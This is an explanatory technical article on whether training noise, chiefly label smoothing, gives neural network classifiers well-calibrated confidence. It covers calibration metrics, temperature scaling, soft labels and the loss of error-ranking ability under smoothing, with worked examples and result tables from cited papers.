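# Does training noise give neural networks honest uncertainty or only its appearance?

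## What honest uncertainty means and how it is measured

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how much to trust a model's answers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training fits to examples. Networks that sort things into categories usually attach a probability to each answer, and people and other software act on that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a human doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low.

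Many common methods deliberately disturb a network's training by softening the labels (label smoothing), adding random numbers to inputs or weights (noise injection), switching off random units (dropout) or blending pairs of examples (mixup). Engineers adopted these methods mostly to raise accuracy on new data, but several also bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Whether that confidence is informative about a particular answer is a separate question, and answering it requires some definitions.

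### From logits to confidence

A classifier picks one of K classes. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is the first class, with confidence 0.84. Doubling all three logits keeps the same answer but raises the confidence to 0.98. Changing the overall size of the logits can therefore change the confidence a lot without changing any prediction.

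Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. If answers with confidence 0.84 are right 84% of the time, that is a result of training.

### Why one-hot training breeds overconfidence

In ordinary training, each example has a one-hot label, which gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which finite logits cannot produce. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore still lower its loss by scaling up its logits.

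In the small example, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 2.17 to 4.02 if the second class is correct. A network that classifies its whole training set correctly has no training examples of the second kind, so almost nothing in the loss keeps the logits from growing. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) derives the general result that, when the direction of the logit vector is fixed, increasing its magnitude lowers the loss on any example the network already classifies correctly.

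In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) followed the process through a full training run of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After the 150th pass through the data, when they cut the learning rate tenfold, the average loss on test images began to rise. The entire rise came from images that the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network had grown more confident in its predictions, concentrating more probability on a single class whether or not that class was correct.

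Larger networks have more capacity to do this. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In their other experiments, greater depth, greater width and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have proved causation. They also found that test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse, so the network gained accuracy as it became overconfident. When Mukhoti and colleagues stopped training early, at the point with the best calibration, test error was significantly higher.

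Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, ask why minimising cross-entropy produces false probabilities when it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities minimise it in expectation. Much of the answer is that training minimises it only on the training set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured calibration separately on training and test data and found that networks of many designs were close to calibrated on their training examples. On this account, an overfitted network's confidence matches its accuracy on the training data but not on new data. In one run, a network learned to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images. Early on, its calibration error was below 5 percentage points on both sets, even though it misclassified more than 20% of test images. By the end, its training error was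 near zero, almost all its predictions carried very high confidence, and its calibration error on test images had grown nearly as large as its error rate on them.

Two recent papers report the same pattern. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven released models that reconstruct scenes from images. Fully optimising the confidence output for the training loss made it calibrated on training frames but overconfident on held-out ones. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, found an extreme case in a small image network trained with the optimiser Muon, which produced unusually large gaps between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. The network had almost no calibration error on the training data but was severely overconfident on the test data.

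Overfitting probably does not fully explain miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical results in which calibration first worsens and then improves, or the reverse, as a model gains parameters. Networks are also not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several current designs are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection in a thousand classes, but its confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. Such models are trained with very large pretraining runs and heavy regularisation (the general name for measures against overfitting, including training noise). Their underconfidence is compatible with the mechanism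 above, because a method that lowers confidence can lower it too far.

### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its answers is right. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$. A test set is finite and confidence varies continuously, so nobody can check this value by value. The usual substitute is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n test cases into M bins by confidence, takes the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

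$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A reliability diagram plots the same accuracies against confidence, and a calibrated model lies on the diagonal.

The choice of bins affects ECE. Suppose one bin holds 100 cases at confidence 0.92, of which 99 are right, and 100 cases at 0.98, of which 91 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though each group is off by seven percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors in this way, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the usual 15 bins underestimated the error for some datasets and models.

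Narrower bins bring noise instead, because each holds fewer cases. In a bin of 25 cases with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about six points, and because ECE takes absolute values, these gaps don't cancel across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the resulting bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. It recommends bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes another problem with equal-width bins: because confidences crowd near 1, one or two bins usually supply most of the total.

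How much this distorts a comparison depends on the data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2, whose stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers, and found that ECE on a multiple-subject exam changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, found small changes for most methods between 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The difference is probably related to how finely graded the confidences are. More bins or better estimators cannot fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared version of the error is reliable on finite data without assumptions about that data. A difference of one percentage point between two methods on a small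 test set is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

The Brier score needs no bins. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it to grade weather forecasts. It is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer i and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many papers instead sum the squared errors over all classes, which gives different numbers. Lower is better. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability.

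*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra that makes the score useful here. Sort the cases into groups that share a confidence value. Group j has confidence $c_j$ and accuracy $a_j$ and makes up a share $s_j$ of all cases, and $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. Expanding the square and adding and subtracting $a_j^2$ gives

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{a}(1 - \bar{a}) \;-\; \sum_j s_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \sum_j s_j (c_j - a_j)^2$$

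The first term depends only on how often the model is right. The subtracted sum, called resolution, grows as accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The added sum is called reliability, although a large value is bad. It is the squared counterpart of ECE.

### Three forecasters

An example with 1,000 cases shows how far these measures can diverge. Three forecasters give the same answers, and each gets 800 right. They are right on 665 of the 700 cases in the easy group (95%) and 135 of the 300 in the hard group (45%). They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

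| Forecaster | Confidence on the 700 easy cases | Confidence on the 300 hard cases | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.108 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.127 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Forecaster B has 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs. In 665 × 165 of them, the right answer comes from the easy group and the wrong one from the hard group, so the right answer has higher confidence. Another 665 × 35 + 135 × 165 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 132,500 out of 160,000, or 0.83. All of forecaster A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

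A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Its 0.80 is an average over one group with 95% accuracy and another with 45%, a hidden spread that statisticians call grouping loss. C is overconfident by 4 points on the easy cases and 25 on the hard ones, but its confidence distinguishes risky cases as well as B's does. With 80% accuracy, all three forecasters have the same baseline Brier score of 0.16. Resolution lowers the score by 0.0525 for both B and C, and poor calibration adds about 0.02 back to C's. C therefore has a better Brier score than A, even though its ECE is worse.

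The practical consequence shows up in selective classification, where the system answers only when confidence passes a threshold and leaves the remaining cases to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those. With $g_i = 1$ for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one, and $e_i = 1$ for an error,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

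With a threshold of 0.90, B and C both answer the 700 easy cases with 35 errors, which is 70% coverage at 5% risk. A person reviews the other 300, which contain 165 of the 200 mistakes. With A, any threshold accepts all 1,000 cases or none, and picking 700 at random would still leave a risk of about 20%. Varying the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, and the best point on it depends on how serious an error is.

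Only the order of the confidences matters here. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* by raising the true probability of each predicted class to the 1,000th power. The results are useless as probabilities, yet they rank the cases as well as any method could. But a user who takes C's confidences at face value and accepts every prediction above 0.60 will accept all the hard cases, which have a 55% error rate. Choosing the threshold on held-out data with known answers avoids this problem.

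In trained networks, too, better calibration doesn't always bring better separation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested popular calibration methods on standard image datasets and found that most of them either didn't help detect errors or made detection worse. Many of the methods matched average confidence to accuracy but also moved the confidences of right and wrong answers closer together, like a move from network C towards network A in the example.

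### Repair after training

C's fault is easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. Engineers choose T by minimising cross-entropy on held-out examples, without changing the network. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted classes stay the same. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%.

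Suppose C chooses among ten classes and spreads its leftover probability evenly over the other nine. A temperature of 1.4 turns 0.99 and 0.70 into about 0.93 and 0.49, and ECE drops from 0.10 to about 0.02. Some error remains because the easy group needs a temperature of about 1.3 and the hard group about 1.5. AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the cases does not change. With more than two classes, a change of temperature can reorder some cases, since each confidence depends on all the logits, but it does not do so here. Temperature scaling does not help A, which gives every case the same confidence and would still do so after scaling.

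The audit of 3D reconstruction models found a real counterpart of C. In all seven models, confidence ranked the errors within an image well. A correction with two constants per model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking. The correction was accurate for a dataset as a whole but not for individual scenes, because the spread of errors varies from scene to scene.

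If a training-noise method only lowers confidence across the board, rescaling can do the same with a single number that takes seconds to fit. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and concluded that steps to improve calibration during training are unnecessary when a correction is applied afterwards. To be worth using, training noise would therefore have to improve something that rescaling cannot, such as separation or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

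An ensemble is an alternative that takes more computation. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. The members tend to agree where the training data support only one answer and to differ elsewhere, so averaging lowers confidence mainly where the data allow several answers. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated on both familiar and changed data. They also cite earlier studies in which an ensemble was no better calibrated than its members. This can easily happen when the members are already calibrated, because averaging may then push their joint confidence too low.

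### Ignorance, chance and changed data

B might be right on only 45% of the hard cases because the photographs are blurred, and no amount of training would reveal which animal they show. This uncertainty, which comes from the case itself, is called aleatoric. Or the photographs may be sharp but show breeds missing from the training set. The uncertainty is then epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more examples would help. B's confidence is 0.45 either way. A hospital using a model to read scans would have the same problem, because the confidence alone would not show whether to order a better scan or distrust the software.

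Epistemic uncertainty is the harder kind to get from a softmax output. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on cats and dogs that is given a picture of a bird. The probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must still add up to one, leaving no probability for "neither". Large logits on such a picture produce high confidence without relevant evidence. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this fault, however good the ECE, because it contains only cats and dogs.

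The bird is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Milder shifts are routine. Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes of scanner in mammography, of staining protocol in tissue slides, and of location in wildlife photography, along with changes in how common each class is. Calibration depends on both the model and the data, so a model can lose it without changing. If new data contain twice as many hard cases but B is still right on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, its accuracy falls to 65% and it remains calibrated. But if a new scanner lowers its accuracy on easy cases to 80% while its confidence stays at 0.95, B is no longer calibrated. A correction fitted on the old data may even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of one current image model, EVA,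 by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

### The tests

"Honest" is a word for people, and a network has no need of intentions to produce well-behaved probabilities. Here it describes properties of the numbers and attributes no intention to the model. Four tests apply to every method:

1. Does confidence match accuracy? ECE and reliability diagrams measure this, and the Brier score does so in part.
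2. Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? The measures are AUROC and selective risk at a given coverage.
3. Does confidence fall where evidence is lacking? This calls for inputs that the training data cover thinly or not at all.
4. Do these properties survive a shift in the data?

Language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, need a fifth test of whether the stated confidence follows the internal signal. An image classifier has one obvious confidence, its largest softmax probability. A language model has softmax probabilities over the next token, and it can also write "I am 95% sure", which is itself a string of predicted tokens. The first four tests also need more care here, because calibration on the next token differs from calibration on the answer to a question, a distinction Mattei and Loureiro make, and a correct answer can be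 worded in many ways. The written percentage may agree with the probabilities and activations inside the model, or it may be a habit of phrasing. In the GPT-5.2 results, most of the stated values fell on two or three numbers, such as 95 and 100. A scale that coarse could still be calibrated on average, as A is, while leaving out most of the information in the model's internal signals about which answers are likely to be wrong.

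## How label smoothing lowers confidence

Label smoothing changes only the labels, which makes it the easiest kind of training noise to analyse. A few lines of algebra give its effect on an ideal learner. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to raise accuracy on ImageNet, and it is now common in training image, speech and translation models.

### The smoothed label and its loss

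An engineer picks a strength a between 0 and 1, shrinks the one-hot label by the factor 1 − a, and spreads the freed probability equally over all K classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

With ten classes and a = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Roschewitz and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for a. Definitions differ slightly between papers. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, divide a among the wrong classes only, so the correct class keeps 1 − a.

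Write $q_k$ for the probability that the model gives to class k. Putting the smoothed label into the cross-entropy loss splits it into two parts:

$$L = (1-a)\,\bigl(-\log q_{\text{label}}\bigr) \;+\; a\,\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k\Bigr)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, scaled down slightly. The second part is smallest when every class has probability 1/K and grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, so it pulls the output towards the uniform distribution.

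This pull stops the logits from growing indefinitely. In the earlier example, where the logits were 4, 2 and 1 and the first class was correct, doubling the logits lowered the ordinary loss. With a = 0.1, doubling them raises the smoothed loss from 0.34 to 0.35, and tripling them raises it to 0.50. With ten classes and the same a, the smoothed loss on a training example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5.

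### What a perfect learner would output

Suppose that 90% of the photographs of a certain blurred kind show cats. Each photograph has its own one-hot label, and over many of them the labels average out to the true probabilities $p_k$. The smoothed labels average out to $(1-a)p_k + a/K$. Cross-entropy against an average label t equals the entropy of t, which is fixed, plus a distance between t and the model's output (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence). That distance is zero only when the output equals t. The best possible output is therefore

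$$q_k = (1-a)\,p_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

With a = 0.1 and K = 10 classes, label smoothing lowers a true probability of 0.90 to 0.82, and 1.00 to 0.91. The reduction is a(p − 1/K), where p is the true probability, so it is largest when p is highest and is zero for a pure guess, where p = 1/K.

A learner with unlimited data and a perfect fit would be calibrated under ordinary training but underconfident with smoothing. If it were right 80% of the time, its ECE would be 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.10), or 7 percentage points. This error would be easy to correct, because the formula preserves the order of the confidences and anyone who knows a can solve it for p. But Xia and colleagues point out that real networks do not fit all parts of the data equally well, and in practice smoothing damages the order too, as the next section explains.

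### Two errors that offset each other

Smoothing can improve calibration because it offsets the confidence that real networks gain from overfitting. Suppose overfitting puts average confidence 5 points above accuracy and smoothing lowers confidence by 8 points. Confidence ends up 3 points too low, and ECE has probably improved. If overfitting adds only 2 points, the same smoothing leaves confidence 6 points too low, and calibration gets worse. Real effects don't simply add like this, but the published results follow the same pattern.

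Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) provided early evidence in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* They trained image classifiers and an English-to-German translation model with and without smoothing, and compared smoothing with temperature scaling. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) give more recent figures for images in *FedLAS*. Desai and Durrett tested BERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text, on judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and on choosing the most likely continuation of a situation (SWAG). The table gives ECE in percentage points.

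| Task and network | Source | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Ordinary training, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Müller and colleagues | 15.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | Müller and colleagues | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Translation, Transformer | Müller and colleagues | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Bahavan and colleagues | 13.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
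| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Bahavan and colleagues | 5.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| SNLI, BERT | Desai and Durrett | 2.5 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| SWAG, BERT | Desai and Durrett | 2.5 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

Smoothing helped the networks that started out badly calibrated and harmed BERT, which was already close to calibrated. Temperature scaling did about as well as smoothing or better in every row. The algebra roughly predicts the size of the harm on SNLI. At BERT's 90% accuracy, a perfect learner would be 8.5 points underconfident under Desai and Durrett's version of smoothing. BERT started out 2.5 points overconfident, so the predicted error is 6 points, and the measured error was 7.1. The formula is less accurate on SWAG, where it predicts about 7 points and the measured error was 10.

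Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, varied the smoothing strength on a similar three-class sentence task. The starting model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 3.6 points. At strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, ECE rose to 7.7, 9.9 and 20.1 points. For perfect learners with the same accuracies, the formula gives 8.6, 13.2 and 22.1 points. The test set had only 467 items, so the small differences mean little, but ECE clearly rises with smoothing strength.

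Bahavan and colleagues measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found that nearly all the error under ordinary training was overconfidence. Label smoothing reduced overconfidence but made many other predictions underconfident.

The right strength therefore depends on how overconfident a network would otherwise be, which varies with its size, its training and the difficulty of the data, and can't be determined from accuracy alone. On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues got good calibration with a = 0.05, which sets a target confidence of 0.95 on training images, although networks of this kind classified only about 72% of new images correctly. Average confidence on new images must therefore have been some 20 points below the training target. Their plots show that images that were tightly clustered in training were spread out in the validation set, which explains the lower confidence.

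*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested versions of an image network, EfficientNet-B4, trained with different amounts of smoothing. Before any rescaling, the best amount depended on how badly the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. The paper concludes that smoothing biases confidence much as a temperature does, except that the amount is not fitted to data.

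Bahavan and colleagues instead adjust the smoothing strength for each training example according to the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, this cut the smoothed ResNet-50's ECE from 3.6 to 1.3 points, but with the deeper ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, it raised ECE from 6.1 to 7.5.

### Accuracy and wrong labels

The case for smoothing is stronger when the goal is accuracy. Müller and colleagues list earlier results in which it cut one network's ImageNet error from 23.1% to 22.8% and word errors in speech recognition from 8.9% to 7.0% or lower. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger ImageNet gain for DeiT-Small, an image transformer, whose accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.9%. In Müller and colleagues' own image experiments, however, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to +0.6 points. Someone who mainly wants accuracy may still reasonably choose smoothing and correct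 the confidence later, but the correction can fail. In Desai and Durrett's tests, temperature scaling raised the smoothed BERT's ECE on SNLI from 7.1 to 8.4.

Training data with wrong labels provide a theoretical argument as well. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, consider a network that memorises every training label, right or wrong. Let c be the share of correct labels and m the probability that the smoothed label leaves on the given class. With two classes, the loss measured against the true labels is

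$$-c\log m - (1-c)\log(1-m)$$

and it is lowest at m = c. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the best smoothed label keeps 0.90 on the given class. The network's confidence then equals the rate at which its memorised answers are right. Measured test losses on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, closely followed the predicted pattern. If the test labels contain the same share of random errors, the best value falls to c² + (1 − c)², or 0.82, the chance that two independently corrupted labels agree.

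The cancellation argument also applies here, and a constant correction is the right one because the errors are random. But the argument assumes that the network memorises its wrong labels. A network that averages over them is already less confident, since random wrong labels have the same average as smoothed ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows this effect in a classifier trained on labels supplied by a language model. With the original labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. ECE fell only from 7.0 to 6.4 points at the 10% level, even though the classifier had gone from overconfident to underconfident. Each noise level had only one run. The labels used to fit the temperatures were also corrupted, so the experiment cannot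 separate the effect of that corruption from the effect of training on wrong labels. Still, adding smoothing to such a model would probably make its underconfidence worse.

### What smoothing removes inside the network

Müller and colleagues also looked at the last hidden layer. The network computes the logit for each class by comparing this layer's activity with a template for that class. Because a smoothed label gives all the wrong classes the same probability, training favours activity that is close to the correct template and equally far from all the others. They picked three classes at a time and projected the activity onto the plane through the three templates. The examples formed broad clusters under ordinary training, but with smoothing the clusters became tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Smoothing also nearly erased a gradual transition between poodles and tench,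 a kind of fish, that had made it possible to measure how much a given poodle resembled a tench.

To measure how much information was lost, they estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two quantities were which of 600 training images of aeroplanes and dogs the network had received, and the difference between its two logits. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above log 2. A value of exactly log 2 would mean that the logits could be used to identify the image's class but nothing else about it.

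The missing detail matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout and one-hot labels had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate of 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. A teacher's probabilities help the student because they show which wrong classes an example resembles, and smoothing had removed most of that information.

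Networks with such tight clusters were well calibrated on new data, which Müller and colleagues called somewhat surprising. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) links excessive tightness to overconfidence, but also reports that smaller weights and features counteract the overconfidence. A network can therefore have tight clusters and moderate confidence as long as its logits stay small.

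Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, takes a more favourable view of the discarded detail. An information bottleneck is a training goal that keeps what an input reveals about the label and compresses the rest. With input X, label Y and model output T, it asks for

$$\text{the largest } I(T;Y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;T) \le r$$

where I is mutual information and r limits how much the output may reveal about the input. Kudo proves that smoothing reaches the best possible trade-off under two assumptions: the network can fit any output to any training example, and no input appears with two different labels. Ordinary training ends at the point on the optimal curve where the output retains all the information about the training labels. Raising a moves the solution along the curve towards stronger compression.

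In one experiment, Kudo pasted handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to recognise only the photographs. Kudo then used a second classifier to identify the digits from each network's last hidden layer. It did much worse when the network had been trained with label smoothing, so smoothing had removed distracting information about the digits, although accuracy on the photographs did not rise significantly.

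Whether losing detail is harmful thus depends on the detail. A network can safely ignore a digit pasted over an animal, because the digit gives no information about the animal. Losing a dog's resemblance to another breed is harmful, since that resemblance is a reason to doubt the answer. Zhou and colleagues also consider the tight clusters harmful because features that keep little beyond the class are less useful when engineers adapt a network to a new task.

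Kudo's second assumption also excludes much of the uncertainty that honest confidence should reflect. A standard dataset contains each blurred photograph once, with one label, so no labels conflict even where the right answer is uncertain. When Kudo used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from several people for each image, uniform smoothing was no longer optimal. Kudo suggests this is probably because a uniform distribution doesn't account for similarities between classes.

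### Labels from people who disagree

If 62 of 100 people choose one label, 25 another and 13 a third, those shares can serve as a "soft label" for training. Like a smoothed label, a soft label puts less than full probability on the top class, but the amount varies from example to example. Kohli compared soft and smoothed labels on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgements of whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

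One measure was the correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of the human answers. Training on the majority label gave 0.487. Label smoothing at five strengths gave between 0.446 and 0.489, which was no noticeable improvement. Soft labels gave 0.643. Because training and testing used the same kind of human data, Kohli repeated the comparison with 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for testing. Soft labels still gave the higher correlation, 0.577 compared with 0.417.

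Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the human ones overall, but it did much worse than soft labels on the items with the least disagreement. On that third of items, its KL divergence at a = 0.5 was 0.265, against 0.121 for soft labels. On the third with the most disagreement, it did slightly better than soft labels, at 0.143 against 0.167. Kohli also split a version of the Brier score into the parts described in the previous section. Smoothing at a = 0.3 cut the calibration part from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. It had made the model less confident on average without helping it tell ambiguous items from clear ones. Soft labels improved both parts, to 0.005 and 0.171.

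ECE would have favored ordinary training over soft labels. Measured against the majority label, it was 3.6 points for ordinary training and 9.8 for soft labels. Soft labels scored worse because this measure treats the majority answer as certain, so 62% confidence on an item with a 62% majority counts as underconfident.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found that soft labels also helped on politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Compared with majority labels, soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human answers by an average of 32% across three datasets, and accuracy held steady or rose. They did not test label smoothing as an alternative. Some of the reported benefit of soft labels may come from correcting mistakes, since asking more people can change which label has the majority. To control for this, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026),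 in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new judgements on images of digits, then trained one set of networks on the new majority labels and another on the full distributions. Training on the distributions produced modest gains in accuracy and larger gains in calibration on difficult images.

Human disagreement mainly reveals aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity of the example itself. An image that every annotator recognises may still be unlike anything in the network's training data, and a soft label does not show this. Soft labels are also expensive because they require several annotators per item. In Kohli's experiments, three annotators per item achieved 81% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the improvement in identifying ambiguous items. Twenty annotators achieved 89% of the improvement in identifying ambiguous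 items.

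## Why label smoothing makes errors harder to spot

Real networks trained with label smoothing are worse at ranking their answers by confidence than networks trained on one-hot labels, sometimes by a wide margin. A user therefore can't correct for smoothing just by lowering the acceptance threshold. That should be enough for a perfect learner, because smoothing leaves its confidences in the same order.

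### The damage in trained networks

Zhu and colleagues found this while checking whether popular calibration methods help detect errors. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with ordinary cross-entropy and with five alternatives. The alternatives were mixup; label smoothing; focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well; CS-KD, which pushes the network towards similar outputs for images of the same class; and L1, a penalty on the size of the logits. The table gives the average AUROC for seven combinations of dataset and network.

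| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
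| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.855 |

Ordinary training had the highest AUROC in every row. Smoothing had the lowest in all four CIFAR-10 rows, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Focal loss barely changed ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 while cutting its ECE from 4.1 to 1.6 percentage points, so calibration can improve without making confidence much worse at separating correct predictions from errors. Mixup cut ECE less, from 4.1 to 3.0 points, and lowered AUROC more.

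For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage rose from 1.0% to 2.5% with smoothing. When the confidence threshold was set so that 95% of correct answers passed, about 45% of errors also passed, with or without smoothing. Since AUROC covers all thresholds and smoothing made little difference at this lenient one, most of the loss in AUROC must come from stricter thresholds. Smoothing had moved errors up among the answers with the highest confidence, which are the ones a cautious user would accept.

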